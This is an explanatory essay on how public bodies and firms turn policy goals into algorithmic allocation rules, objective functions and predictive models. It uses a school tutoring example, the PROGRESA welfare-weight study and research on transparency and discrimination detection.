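# Specifying objectives for algorithmic decision systems

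## From a policy goal to a decision about a person

An algorithmic decision system is a combination of software, staff and procedures that turns information about a person or a case into a decision. Public bodies use such systems to decide who gets a housing voucher, a kidney or a fire inspection, and firms use them in lending and hiring. Some systems use written rules that assign a decision to each category of case. Others use an objective function, a formula that gives every possible result a number, and the software searches for the decisions that make that number as large or as small as possible.

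The word "algorithm" can refer both to a set of decision rules and to the software that carries them out. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) uses it in both senses. It describes how Stanford Medical Center's scheme for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put high-level administrators ahead of frontline workers. Staff there blamed a "very complex algorithm", but the software had correctly carried out the rules that Stanford's own decision-makers had chosen.

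### One hundred places, one thousand pupils

Suppose a school district has 1,000 pupils in ninth grade (the first year of most American high schools) and money to tutor 100 of them. The case is invented, but such shortages are fairly common. Congress gave US schools nearly $190.5 billion in pandemic relief between March 2020 and March 2021, and some of it paid for intensive tutoring. The money ran out in phases between 2022 and 2024. *Can High-Impact Tutoring Survive Post-Pandemic Funding Loss?* (Goodnight, October 2026) reported that some districts had since reduced or paused their programmes.

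The district could leave the choice to its school counsellors, who know the pupils and may have heard about a bereavement or an eviction that no record shows. It could wait for parents to ask. It could hold a lottery in which every pupil has a one in ten chance, or a weighted lottery with better odds for pupils who have low marks and little money. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, describe all of these as methods that institutions use when they don't have enough for everyone. They asked a national sample of American parents about the fairness of these methods, a simple rule and a predictive model. A majority thought the model fairer than each of the others.

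A bureaucratic rule assigns a decision or a priority to a category of case without stating what outcome the decision should maximise. The district's rule might be that a pupil gets a tutor if last year's maths score was in the bottom 30 percent and the family earns less than $40,000. Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, list three steps for producing such a rule by hand. Officials first pick the attributes that matter, here test scores and income. They then divide each continuous measure into categories, here "below 30 percent" and "below $40,000". Finally, they decide what priority each combination of categories gets. This procedure does not ensure that exactly 100 pupils are eligible. If 240 qualify, the district has to tighten the cut-offs or find another way to choose among them.

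A points system deals with that difficulty by ranking every pupil. The district might give 3 points for a test score in the bottom quarter, 2 for low family income, 2 for more than fifteen absences and 1 for a change of school during the year, then fill the places from the highest total down, with some way of breaking ties. A pupil with a low score and twenty absences has 5 points and goes ahead of a pupil from a poor family who has just moved, who has 3. People choose the weights, presumably after some debate. American vaccine priorities, kidney waiting lists and housing voucher schemes have all used systems of this kind.

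A computer sets a predictive model's weights by finding which combinations of characteristics, such as marks and absences, tended to precede failure in the records of past pupils. The model then gives each current pupil a number. Schools call this an early warning system, but the name can also cover simpler methods. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) points out that a rule that raises an alarm when a pupil's average grade drops below some level can do the same job. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that some predictive models assign whole-number points to a handful of characteristics. On paper these models resemble a committee's points system, but their points were derived by a computer from past outcomes rather than picked by people.

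### How the model arrives at a name

The process begins with a stated goal, which in this case is the district board's announcement that it wants to help struggling pupils catch up. The intended outcome is the change the board hopes for, something like pupils who understand more and go on to do well. The school database has no column that records this outcome.

The people who build the model need a target variable, a recorded quantity for the model to predict. In the scheme that Johnson and Zhang put to parents, the target was whether a pupil would have to repeat ninth grade. A repeated year is easy to look up, but it is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome the board cares about. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants to hire "good" sales staff, cannot say how to measure a personable manner, and settles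 for predicted sales figures. The employer is then solving a different problem. The same can happen to the district, whose board never said whether "struggling" meant failing the year, reading badly or being unhappy at school. If the board leaves that open, whoever picks the target variable makes the policy choice for it, as Levy and colleagues observe of public-sector models generally.

The district then needs training data, such as its records from the past ten years. For each former pupil, these contain the inputs, or features, such as test scores, attendance and family finances, and the answer, which is whether the pupil repeated the year. *Lost in Translation* (2022), an interview study of machine learning in education, describes training as the search for a function that turns the inputs into something close to the recorded answers and also works for new pupils.

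The loss function defines "close" by measuring how wrong a set of predictions is as a single number. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) illustrates this with the textbook case of fitting a straight line through a scatter of dots, where the "best" line is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. The district can do the same with yes-or-no answers by writing 1 for a pupil who repeated the year and 0 for one who did not. The method works the same way for ten thousand pupils as for two, so suppose there are two former pupils, the first of whom repeated the year. A model that gave them chances of 0.8 and 0.3 was off by 0.2 and 0.3, so its loss is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. A model that gave them 0.6 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. Training would select the first model because its loss is lower.

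The process involves two algorithms. The first is the training procedure, which searches for the smallest loss. The second is the finished model, which staff can apply to a pupil who was not in the training data. When they enter a current pupil's records, the model returns a score. A score of 0.72, for instance, means the model estimates a 72 percent chance that the pupil will repeat the year.

To set a cut-off, the district sorts the 1,000 scores and finds the 100th highest. If that score is 0.58, the cut-off is 0.58. Here the district has chosen the cut-off solely to fit its budget. In other cases, the choice may depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. A bank, for example, may weigh the money it loses on a bad loan against the profit it misses by refusing a good customer.

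The score does not always determine the final decision. A counsellor may look at the list and move somebody up. Even an accurate prediction helps nobody if staff do nothing useful with it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, mention a large pilot in which software suggested the most suitable job programme for each unemployed person and caseworkers largely ignored it. They also report mixed results from education. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that data-guided advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, while an observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect on pupils' success.

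### The objective in symbols

Everything so far has concerned predicting who will fail. The district's actual problem is whom to tutor, and that can go into a single line. Number the pupils from 1 to 1,000. Let d stand for the decision about a pupil, with 1 for a tutor and 0 for no tutor, and let b stand for the benefit that the district predicts for that pupil from having one. Then:

maximise b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + b₁₀₀₀d₁₀₀₀, subject to d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀₀₀ ≤ 100

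The sum on the left is the objective function. The condition on the right is a constraint, a limit that any acceptable answer must satisfy. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) give the general version in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, where a planner chooses a policy that maximizes expected utility while treating no more than a fixed share of the population (one tenth, for the district). The district can solve its version simply by sorting the pupils by b and taking the top 100.

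The hard part is b. The pupils most likely to fail may not be the ones tutoring would help most, and an example with four invented pupils shows how much the two groups can differ.

| Pupil | Chance of repeating the year without a tutor | Chance with a tutor | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| B | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| C | 35% | 15% | 20 points |
| D | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

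If a district has two tutoring places and ranks pupils by risk, it tutors A and B and can expect to prevent 0.35 repeated years. If it ranks them by benefit, it tutors B and C and can expect to prevent 0.5, but pupil A, who is at the highest risk, gets no tutoring.

Whether that is the right answer depends on what the board wants. Liu and colleagues grant that there can be good reasons to put the neediest first, since that fits common ideas of need and desert, but they want the choice made explicit so that people can debate it. The formula works with either view. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues consider a planner who earns credit for every place that goes to one of the worst-off, regardless of what the place does for that person. In the district's notation, b is then the chance that a pupil belongs to that group.

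Benefit is also harder to estimate than risk. Nobody can observe the same pupil both with and without a tutor, so the district has to compare different pupils. That comparison is misleading if counsellors had been assigning tutors to the children they privately thought most promising. A past lottery would help a great deal, because chance alone would have decided who got a tutor. Liu and colleagues find that, in practice, most systems predict an outcome from existing records and do not model past decisions.

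Mitchell and colleagues point out that adding up the benefits treats each person separately, so the sum leaves out the benefit to a friend who picks up some algebra from a tutored pupil. It also treats people symmetrically, so a repeated year counts the same for a child with three older siblings at university as for a child who will leave school over it. A district that dislikes this can change the b values or add constraints, such as a minimum of ten places for each of its schools. Laufer and colleagues call such limits values-driven constraints, to distinguish them from limits that come from scarcity, such as the budget.

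### Three things that people call "the objective"

When a board member, an engineer and a parent talk about the system's objective, they may well mean different things. The board member means the policy's aim, which is to help struggling pupils catch up. The engineer probably means the loss, reasonably, since that is what training minimises. The parent cares about the rule that turns scores into decisions, here "the 100 highest scores get a tutor", because it determines whether their child gets one.

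These can change independently. If a grant pays for another fifty places, the cut-off drops and fifty more pupils get tutors, with the same model and the same loss. A better model would lower the loss, but the improvement may all be among pupils in the middle of the ranking, in which case the same 100 pupils get places. The board could also decide that it cares more about reading than about repeated years, but the software would keep predicting repeated years until someone changed it.

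The loss is the easiest of these to mistake for a technical detail. Squared error penalises a prediction that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount, but a district might consider it worse to overlook a failing child than to give a place to a child who doesn't need it. Laufer and colleagues note that people sometimes choose a loss simply because it is easy to compute with.

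A system's specification is the full set of these choices (target, weights, constraints, the period over which results count, and the population). A specification error is a difference between the specification and the stated goal that changes who gets what. One person could check the tutoring case by hand, but it raises three questions that also apply to much larger systems. Would a parent learn more from a published rule or a published formula? How does repeating a year become a less reliable sign of a child's learning once software uses it to select pupils in order to improve their learning? And if the district did choose the wrong target, why might it still be using it ten years later?

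## What a rule fixes and what an objective function fixes

A bureaucratic rule specifies how to treat each category of case, without referring to what happens to the person afterwards. An objective function assigns a number to each possible result but doesn't list who should get what, so the school district in the tutoring example also has to estimate what each choice would lead to before it can use the function to decide.

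The difference matters most when the facts change. Suppose a trial finds that tutoring does nothing for pupils with more than thirty absences, because they miss the tutoring too. Under the district's points system, those pupils keep their 2 points for absences until the board votes to remove the points. Under the objective function, those pupils fall to the bottom of the list without a vote once staff enter the new estimates, because their predicted benefit drops to zero. If the board changes its aim instead, it has to rewrite its objective but may well keep the same points.

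Starting from an aim can also produce an order of priority that few officials would have written down. *Target the vulnerable?* (Simon and Arnosti, 2023) models a policymaker who allocates short-term rent subsidies to minimise the long-run homeless population. Officials typically favour the most vulnerable applicants or those most likely to stay housed. In the model, either approach can leave a homeless population arbitrarily larger than the best policy would, but the paper derives a different order of priority that comes close to the best. The result holds only for that aim, so a city is not mistaken if it helps the most vulnerable first because it thinks it owes them that.

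Lawyers draw a related line between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because drivers can tell in advance what would break it. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a judge decides afterwards what speed was reasonable in the conditions. An objective function resembles a standard in that it sets a goal without specifying what to do in each case. But a judge can consider anything relevant, while software that maximises a formula uses only the quantities in that formula, with the weights it assigns them.

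### Categories and models in American social policy

In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, Johnson and Zhang study the waiting lists for American housing vouchers and the formulas that states use to fund schools. They compare ranking people by hand-made categories, which they call "categorical prioritization", with ranking them by a predictive model. The methods differ in whether the basis for priority is formal, in the role of power, and in whether people choose the decision rules or a model derives them from data.

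Anyone who trains a model must choose an outcome for it to predict, and so must write down the basis for priority. A housing authority that ranks by category can skip that step. Johnson and Zhang (2019), in *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy*, observe that housing authorities tend to put veterans ahead of households that spend over 30 percent of their income on rent, although helping those households is arguably closer to the purpose of housing assistance. An authority may have good reasons for this order, but it can apply the list without them. However, a model's formal basis for priority is only its target variable, which may not be what the authority's board wanted.

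The evidence on power is less conclusive. In the McCourt School's *How do policymakers decide whom to help?*, a university profile of the research, Johnson notes that points systems for vouchers often rank homelessness below age and disability, and suggests that groups speaking for elderly or disabled people may have more political power. There are other possible reasons for that order, such as an 80-year-old being unable to wait as long. Power also affects individual families, since some parents are better able than others to get through the procedures for certifying that a child has a disability. Johnson and Zhang argue that a model could help with both problems by giving priority to people with addictions who are at high risk of homelessness, whom stigma has pushed down the list, and by using existing administrative records instead of asking families for paperwork.

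That seems right but incomplete, because someone still chooses the outcome. An advocacy group that once lobbied for 3 extra points could lobby for a different target variable, and it might face less opposition because fewer people would understand what was at stake. Johnson also grants that categories have the advantage of leaving room for several values at once, such as age, income and disability, without anyone having to express them as a single outcome.

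A decision rule can use points chosen by a committee or model weights derived from data. A formal objective and weights derived from data usually go together, but they don't have to, so several kinds of system are hard to classify.

### Systems that are hard to place

Homelessness services in Los Angeles have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which gives each person a score. *Learning Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Resources* (Tang et al., 2023) describes its cut-offs. People who score 8 to 17 count as "high risk" and get priority for permanent supportive housing, the most intensive kind of help. Those who score 4 to 7 are recommended for short-term rent subsidies, and those who score below 4 can get only services. Case managers then decide on each person's match.

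One way to classify such a score is to ask whether later events could show it to be wrong. If a model gives many pupils a 0.72 chance of repeating the year and only a third of them do, the model was wrong. But if a points system gives a pupil 5 points, nothing that happens to the pupil later can show that the score was wrong. By this test a hand-made points system is a rule. Johnson and Zhang (2025) also class such systems with rules, because people deliberate over the weights. The VI-SPDAT is harder to classify because two consulting groups designed it, yet the label "high risk" encourages people to read its score as a forecast, and critics have judged it as one. According to Route Fifty's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023), evidence has accumulated that the tool predicts outcomes poorly and disproportionately harms Black people.

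An objective with hard constraints is partly a rule. If the district guarantees a tutor to every pupil whose risk of repeating the year is above 85 percent, it fixes the treatment of that category regardless of what the tutoring achieves. In the earlier example of four pupils and two places, the guarantee gives pupil C's place to pupil A. Because the district also has an objective, it can calculate that this raises the expected number of repeated years by 0.15. With enough constraints, the objective determines very little. If the district promises each of ten schools at least ten of the 100 places, every school gets exactly ten, and the formula only determines which pupils within each school receive them.

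An optimiser can also produce the rule. *Optimal Priority-Based Allocation Mechanisms* gives efficient algorithms for computing the best system of priorities for school places, using only characteristics that policymakers allow, and applies them to data from Boston's public schools. Families would see an ordinary list of priority groups. The objective still governs the system only if officials recompute the list as the data change; a list left unchanged for ten years is a fixed rule, even though it was derived from an objective.

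Software can impose a rule that nobody formally adopted. In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026) describes a tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to recommend whether to detain a person. The agency removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Talbert's other example is the Social Security Administration's eCAT, a program that disability examiners must use. It leads them through a series of screens and produces the explanation that courts later review. Without amending the regulation, the agency once reconfigured eCAT so that examiners could no longer mistakenly rely on a particular medical-vocational rule.

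Talbert would treat software as a binding rule if it meets three conditions: officials must use it for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests; its design rules out reasoning that the law allows; and its output enters the record that courts see. The detention tool is the clearer example because one of its possible outcomes disappeared. Talbert doesn't estimate how many disability claims eCAT's design has changed, and a screen that stops examiners from misapplying a rule may just be enforcing the law. Both tools restrict what officials can do with a kind of case, and their design includes no goal for the restriction, so they work as bureaucratic rules under the definition above.

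Programmers can also change a rule by translating it badly. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes the best-known case, in which programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits computer system between 2004 and 2007. One of them denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that the law did not contain. Citron, a law professor, objected that the programmers had in effect made new policy without the public procedures that policymaking normally involves. Reviewers could at least find such errors by comparing the code with the statute line by line. If Colorado had instead given the software an objective such as "reduce hardship", reviewers would have had no list of correct decisions to check it against.

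### Algorithms as bureaucracies

In these examples, software looks much like an office full of regulations. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) develops that comparison using the work of the sociologist Michel Crozier, who defined a bureaucracy as an organisation that cannot flexibly correct its own errors. Crozier studied a French state-owned industrial monopoly whose rules covered nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they gained power that no rule had given them. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that discretion in algorithmic systems is similarly concentrated wherever people are still uncertain about how the algorithm works. In the tutoring district, the clerk who decides whether a hospital stay counts as an absence might hold that discretion.

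On this view, discretion often helps an organisation in ways it notices only after removing it. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, in which analysts were randomly assigned to receive their cases from managers or from an algorithm. The algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, apparently because managers had been using their judgement to match cases with analysts. A better algorithm might have done as well as the managers. Suggested completion dates, which the experiment randomised separately, raised the share by about 4 points.

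The comparison with bureaucracy fits a finished model better than it fits the objective the model was trained on. Pääkkönen and colleagues group supervised machine learning with rule-based software because neither can change its criteria while making a decision. The two are alike for a pupil on the wrong side of a cut-off. They differ over several years, because a district that retrains a model on new records can change its criteria without agreeing on anything new, while a rule changes only if somebody decides to change it.

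A language model following a written policy is less rigid than either a bureaucratic rule or an objective function. Suppose the district gives one all 1,000 pupils' files and tells it to put first "pupils whose home lives have been seriously disrupted". This instruction is a standard. It doesn't list what counts as disruption, as a rule would, or give numbers to compare, as an objective function would, so the model has to decide whether a parent's new night job qualifies. The model's developer trained it with an objective, but that objective concerned text and ratings of answers, not ninth-graders. Changing the instruction to "choose the pupils who will gain most" wouldn't help much, because the model would still have to guess each pupil's gain unless the district supplied estimates.

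Twenty counsellors would each read "seriously disrupted" differently, and their misreadings might partly cancel out, whereas a single model could apply the same misreading to every file. The district can check for this by inventing pairs of files that differ in one detail, such as the night job, and comparing the model's answers. After enough pairs, the district would have a rough picture of the rule the model applies in practice. It would have to repeat the test after any change to the model or the wording.

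### The objective behind a ranking

Some economists would say that rules and objectives differ less than they seem to, because anyone who ranks people has already weighed them against each other. Ranking the four pupils by risk puts A ahead of B, although tutoring lowers A's chance of repeating the year by 5 percentage points and B's by 30. That order maximises the district's total only if preventing a repeated year for A counts at least six times as much as preventing one for B. The ranking therefore implies such a weighting, even if the district has never discussed it.

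In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) turned this reasoning into a statistical method and applied it to PROGRESA, a programme that began paying cash to poor Mexican families in 1997. The payments averaged 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, and depended on school attendance and visits to the doctor. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on income, occupation, housing materials, indigenous language and other characteristics. PROGRESA suits the method because its administrators randomly assigned villages' start dates. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in the summer of 1998 and 186 waited until 2000.

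Because the start was random, Björkegren and colleagues could estimate who benefited by comparing households in early and late villages on three outcomes. They let the effects vary with each household's characteristics. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16 percent and reduced sick days among young children, but it hardly changed how many school days older children missed. It raised consumption more for Indigenous households than for others.

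They then assumed that the policy values enrolling a household according to this formula:

value = w × (v₁ × change in log consumption + v₂ × change in sick days + v₃ × change in missed school days + a)

Here w is the welfare weight, the priority the policy gives to a household of a given kind. It can vary with income, household size, and the age, education and indigenous status of the household's head. The three v's measure how much each outcome matters, and a is the value of enrolling a household regardless of the outcomes. Because consumption enters as a logarithm, an extra peso counts for more in a poorer household.

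The last step is to find the weights that best explain the ranking of the 7,767 households. For any trial set of weights, the computer calculates the probability that the top household would come first, allowing for some random error. It then removes that household, calculates the probability that the next one would come first among the rest, and continues down the list. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole ranking, and the computer keeps the weights that make this likelihood highest.

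On the study's logarithmic scale, where zero means no difference, being indigenous raised a household's place in the ranking by 0.606. The implied welfare weight was −0.174 (95 percent confidence interval −0.225 to −0.042), so the policy ranked households as if a gain to an indigenous household were worth about 0.84 times the same gain to a similar non-indigenous household. Indigenous households still ranked higher because they benefited so much. A policy with equal welfare weights would have raised their place by 1.987 instead of 0.606.

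Björkegren and colleagues also did the reverse calculation, from values to rankings. The table shows their results. A positive number in the middle columns means higher priority.

| What the policy values | Indigenous household | Higher income (log) | School days missed per child per month | Sick days per young child per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual 1999 score | 0.606 | −0.237 | 0.169 | 0.645 |
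| Same outcomes, equal welfare weights | 1.987 | −0.183 | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Consumption only | 2.372 | −0.375 | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Schooling only | −0.114 | 0.303 | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Health only | −0.023 | 0.178 | 0.172 | 0.600 |

An anti-poverty programme that cared only about school attendance would have favoured richer families, which is probably not something its supporters would have guessed.

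About 55 percent of the value implied by the policy for the programme's effect came from the transfer itself, about 45 percent from consumption and less than 1 percent from health and schooling. The low share for health and schooling does not necessarily contradict official documents, which had stressed children's health and education. Parents choose how much to spend on a doctor or on school, and for outcomes that households choose, the method measures only how far the policy's valuation differs from theirs. The estimated weight on children's health would therefore be near zero even if the government cared a great deal about it, as long as the government thought that parents cared just as much.

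### When the inference fails

Many sets of weights can fit the same ranking. An analyst could even set all the outcome weights to zero and attribute the whole ranking to officials preferring some households to others. To rule this out, Björkegren and colleagues need characteristics that affect how much a household benefits but that officials did not care about in themselves. They use fine details of who lives in the household, such as the number of men aged 55 or over. The assumption that officials did not care about these details in themselves is plausible for PROGRESA, but it would fail if the ministry had wanted to help older men.

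The finding about indigenous households is also sensitive to how the analysis is done. An earlier version of the study, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022), estimated the benefits with a machine-learning method and put the weight on indigenous households 11.7 percent below that on others. In the 2025 version, the weight turns positive if the analyst assumes an extra peso counts the same for everyone, looks only at who was eligible instead of the full ranking, or fixes the outcome weights in advance. In most of these variations the weight is still smaller than the ranking alone would suggest, so that finding is fairly solid, but the claim that the policy valued indigenous households less than others is not.

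Even a firm estimate of the implied weights would not show what officials wanted. To build the poverty score, they divided households into poor and not poor by income per head, then used a statistical procedure to find which characteristics best reproduced that division. Village meetings reviewed the lists and changed a few households' status. The score was therefore close to a predictive model with income poverty as its target, and nobody involved needed a view on how much a gain to an indigenous family should count. Officials also could not have known the results of a trial that had not yet happened. In 2003 the government adopted a new score that gave more priority to older and smaller households, and the implied weight on indigenous households moved from −0.174 to 0.062. Officials may have changed their minds about indigenous families, but the shift could equally be a side effect of the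 other changes.

Some rankings come from people who never shared an aim. If one faction on a committee wins points for veterans and another wins points for large families, the method still returns the weights that fit best and treats whatever they don't explain as random error. The weights may describe a view that no member held. As a partial check, the 2022 version of the study suggests testing whether two policies of the same government imply the same weights. If they don't, no single set of values explains both.

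A rule may also fail to achieve what its makers wanted. In *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design*, Waldinger (2019) used waiting-list data from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to compare how American cities allocate public housing. The best system depended on how much a city values redistribution, but many cities use systems that would be suboptimal in Cambridge. An analyst who assumed that every city had chosen well would wrongly treat a poorly chosen system as evidence of what the city wanted.

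A ranking can imply an objective that nobody is committed to. Suppose new research found that indigenous families gained even more from PROGRESA than the trial indicated. Their priority under the poverty score would stay the same, and an economist would calculate a lower implied weight for them, whereas a stated objective with fixed weights would raise their priority. Implied weights are still useful before a government adopts a rule, because officials who learn that their draft counts one group's gains at 0.84 of another's can decide whether they meant that.

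### Rules as a benchmark for models

Hand-made categories are the usual alternative to a model, so it is natural to test models against them. The workshop paper *A Baseline that Matters* does this for predictions of which students will drop out of the Polytechnic Institute of Portalegre in Portugal. It compares categorical rules with a family of models, because many models can predict almost equally well yet select different students. Researchers call such a family the Rashomon set. *Allocation Multiplicity*, by Jain, Wang and colleagues, lists what people have hoped to do with it, including finding a less discriminatory model among the equally good ones.

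The Portuguese comparison found that well-designed rules were an effective benchmark and might do better than the models on fairness and simplicity. It covers only one institution, and a rule written with less care might do much worse. The test also measures a rule against an aim that its makers may not have had. Judging categories by how well they pick out future dropouts makes sense for a college that wants to prevent dropping out, but less so for a voucher list that puts veterans first in return for their service.

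## Which is more transparent, a rule or an objective

A parent whose child did not get a tutor would probably call the district's system transparent if she could see why. An auditor would want the records, and the school board would want to know how the system affects the district's pupils. A system can supply one of these kinds of information without the others.

The philosopher Rune Nyrup divides transparency into several parts in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* (2022). Openness means that the right audience can get the information, and comprehensibility means that this audience can understand and use it. Both depend on explicitness, which means that the people who hold the information know it themselves and can put it into words. A district that doesn't publish its points table lacks openness, while one that publishes a file of 4,000 model weights lacks comprehensibility.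 If nobody can remember why the committee gave absences 2 points, the reason isn't explicit, and the district can't explain it even if it wants to.

Nyrup also distinguishes three kinds of transparency by their subject:

- Epistemic transparency concerns the evidence and uncertainty behind a result. The district might tell a parent that her child's score of 0.72 could reasonably be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, and that absences contributed most to it.
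- Retrospective value transparency concerns the values that motivated or influenced a choice. The board might explain that it chose to predict repeated years because each one costs the district an extra year of teaching.
- Prospective value transparency concerns what using the system is likely to do to things people care about. The board might warn that two of its ten schools will get most of the tutors.

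A choice can involve values even if the person making it never thought about them. Nyrup counts a decision as value-laden if someone could reasonably have chosen differently and the alternatives would affect things people care about in different ways. An engineer who picks repeated school years because that column has no missing values has made such a decision, perhaps without any view about what schools are for. Asking about the engineer's motives would then reveal very little about who gains and who loses.

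### The case that algorithms are easier to inspect

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that machine learning, which critics often describe as a black box, can make discrimination easier to prove. They make the same case more briefly in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020). Their argument concerns decisions that pick people from a pool, such as hiring, college admission and pre-trial release.

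The argument's first premise is that anyone who trains a model must give it an outcome to predict, a set of inputs and a collection of past cases. If a police department trains a hiring model to predict how many arrests each applicant will make, for example, the model will rank applicants who are likely to make many above those who would get on well with the neighbourhood.

The second premise is that an organisation can store these ingredients and hand them over. The outcome, inputs, data and training procedure more or less determine the finished model, so an outsider who has them can rebuild it.

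The third premise is that human reasons are much harder to discover. People lie about why they rejected someone, and they may not know the real reason themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which hiring managers spent an average of six seconds on each résumé. If a court asks one of those managers two years later why a candidate was rejected, the manager will probably give a reason, but may well have made it up after the decision without realising.

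They conclude that outsiders can detect discrimination more easily when a decision involves an algorithm, and describe several ways to do it. An investigator can change one fact about an applicant and see whether the decision changes. She can train a second model to predict a different outcome and see whether the gap between men and women shrinks. She can also train her own model on the company's data, and if hers predicts much better, the company may have built a poor one deliberately. The choice of outcome can also be evidence. If a company trained its model on punctuality and says it values punctuality most, but years of its performance reviews hardly mention it, its claim is doubtful.

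The same ingredients can show how much of one goal must be given up to gain more of another. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated college admissions using survey data on 4,274 white and 469 Black students. They compared three models, holding the share of admitted students with a grade average below 2.75 at 14 percent. The model that ignored race admitted a class that was 7 percent Black. A model that first adjusted the school records to give both groups the same averages raised this to 11 percent. A model that used race raised it to 19 percent, because school records predicted college grades differently for the two groups. The figures are rough because the sample included so few Black students, but an admissions committee that reads files one at a time could not make even a rough comparison of this kind. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

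### How far the premises hold

The first premise holds for predictive models, but specifying a target discloses only a limited amount. The tutoring district has to specify "repeated ninth grade" as its target, but it doesn't have to record why. Nyrup thinks this gap is fairly easy to close, since designers can usually explain why they translated a goal into a particular target and what the alternatives were. It is harder to close if the agency has no clear goal to translate. Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai broadly favour government use of machine learning, but their *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) makes it a precondition that officials can specify their objectives precisely.

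The second premise depends on legal safeguards, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. They want the law to require organisations to keep every component of their algorithms, including the training data, and to open them to examination. Without such safeguards, they think, detecting discrimination could become even harder than it is now. Search engines and online advertisers retrain their models constantly and may not keep enough to reconstruct how an earlier version behaved. Public agencies often buy models from companies that want to protect their intellectual property. Kleinberg and colleagues answer the worry about the cost of keeping records by pointing to the Dodd-Frank Act, which made firms record every transaction in a $400 trillion market for swaps, a type of financial contract.

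Nevada uses a model that the public cannot inspect to decide which pupils need extra school funding. The state used to count pupils who were eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches, but now it uses a score from a software company, Infinite Campus. According to the research organisation WestEd (2025), Nevada was the first state to put a machine-learned measure of need into its school funding formula. The model uses about 70 pieces of information about each pupil, including marks and attendance, to identify those at risk of not graduating with their year group. Lawmakers had promised a more transparent formula. In the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*, Chris Daly of the Nevada State Education Association called the resulting "proprietary algorithm" "clearly less transparent". Someone affected by the change told the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, "We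 still don't truly know how it works." The public knows what the model predicts and roughly what goes into it, but that is not enough to run any of the tests that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

The third premise is too strong as they state it. They write that nobody can experiment on human decision-makers as one can on software, yet they cite a well-known experiment that did so. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under different names, and those with typically African-American names got fewer replies. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical method for finding cases where decisions favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, regardless of intent. It works on both human and machine decisions. However, these methods need many decisions and reveal patterns, so they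 can't establish why one manager rejected one applicant, whereas an investigator with access to a model can query it about a single applicant as often as she likes.

A bigger difficulty in applying the argument to rules is that Kleinberg and colleagues compare models with human judgement, as do Coglianese and Lai, who want agencies to judge digital systems side by side with flawed human ones. A written rule is not much like a manager's hunch, because the district can store its points table and anyone can work out what it would do with a different pupil. But the table has no outcome attached, so an investigator can't ask whether it achieves its outcome or what would happen with another one. The argument for models is therefore strong when the alternative is unrecorded judgement, but considerably weaker when the alternative is a rule.

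Even with full access, an investigator can only find what the data contain. Nyrup points out that the usual statistical checks for fairness treat the recorded answers as the truth. Suppose two of the district's schools make pupils repeat ninth grade for bad behaviour and the other eight don't. A model that predicts repeated years perfectly would send extra tutors to badly behaved pupils at those two schools, and a check against the same records would find no errors. To notice the problem, the district would need separate evidence, such as a reading test that every school marks the same way.

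### The person the decision is about

Under the rule "bottom 30 percent in maths and a family income below $40,000", a parent with a school report and a tax return can check her child's case in a minute. Under the points system, she can add up the points, but she can't tell whether 5 is enough until the district publishes the cut-off, which depends on the other children's points. With a learned score, she can't work out the score or tell whether it is high enough. Even if the district published the objective function, she would still need the predicted benefit for her own child, which only the district's model can produce.

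In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people subject to automated decisions must be able to understand which of their personal data an organisation used, and how. An organisation may meet this standard by telling people how far different data would have changed the result, but not by simply handing over the algorithm. For example, the district could tell a parent that her son would have got a tutor if he had missed twelve days of school instead of seven.

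Such an explanation is easy to understand but also easy to overgeneralize. Nyrup notes that these methods test only a few of the possible changes and may wrongly suggest that the same factors matter in similar cases. The boy's neighbour might miss twelve days and still get no tutor, because the model gives absences less weight for pupils with good marks. In the points system, having more than fifteen absences adds 2 points for every pupil.

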